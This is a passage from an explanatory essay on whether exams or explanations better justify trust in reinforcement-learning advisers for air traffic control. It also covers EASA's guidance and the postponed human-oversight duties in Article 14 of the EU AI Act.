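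Neither agent uses deep RL. The case study describes its PPO agent as having passed the exam, but it presents the trial as a "plausible near-future scenario". It also mentions only rule-based and optimisation-based agents as having taken the assessment, and leaves open whether an RL agent should take it. The pass is therefore best read as part of the scenario. The existing PPO agents do much less. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell (2026) trained PPO agents to follow routes, to climb and descend to a given level, and to keep two aircraft apart, whereas a sector full of traffic requires all of this at once.

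An exam shows how well an agent does its job, which no explanation can do. For example, a saliency map might correctly show that an agent attends to the nearest aircraft, even though the agent turns too late. An exam also works for any kind of agent and requires no theory of how it works internally.

But an agent with no near misses in 90 minutes could still average as many as two an hour, at the usual 95% confidence level, if the exercises were a random sample of traffic. The true rate is probably lower because the exercises are deliberately demanding, but more runs of the same kind would not show what happens in conditions that the exam leaves out. A true explanation can, because someone who knows that the drone follows the shoreline can predict trouble in fog before anyone has flown it in fog.

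Grades also do not show why an agent failed. In an interview for CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, NATS researcher Richard Cannon says that one agent failed partly because the team had limited how far ahead it could plan, so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The team needed to know how the agent worked to see that the remedy was faster code rather than a new design.

The case study concerns what to do with an agent that performs well but whose advice its developers cannot fully explain. For an operator, good performance across the intended conditions seems to be stronger evidence than an explanation, and the flow managers in the TAPAS trials already trust an opaque algorithm on that basis. Explanations matter more to the developers who must decide which conditions to test next.

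### What regulators ask for

European aviation rules for AI are still in preparation, but EASA's concept paper distinguishes the explanations operators need while using a system from those developers need while building it and investigators need after an incident. Operators need much less information, but they need it immediately. Speed hardly matters to developers and investigators, who need records. For example, someone investigating the drone's flight into the zone would need the camera's images and the inputs the controller received.

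In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for, whether their evidence covers abnormal conditions, and whether the expected human role is realistic. These questions cover restriction and testing as well as explanation. EASA's proposed Issue 03 is only guidance. The agency first proposed rules in November 2025, for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. The UK has no established route for approving RL-based advice in live airspace, according to the Bluebird case study.

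Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Cooley reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists aviation in the 2028 group, but the Act applies to aviation mainly through the sector's own rules, which must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA's November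 2025 proposal responds to the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

Neither Article 14 nor EASA's list of questions calls for a comparison of operators with and without explanations. A manufacturer could therefore supply a display that explains every action, train operators to read it, and never test whether it improves their decisions. The display could also encourage the over-reliance that Article 14 warns about, as explanations did in the experiment on drone intrusion alerts.
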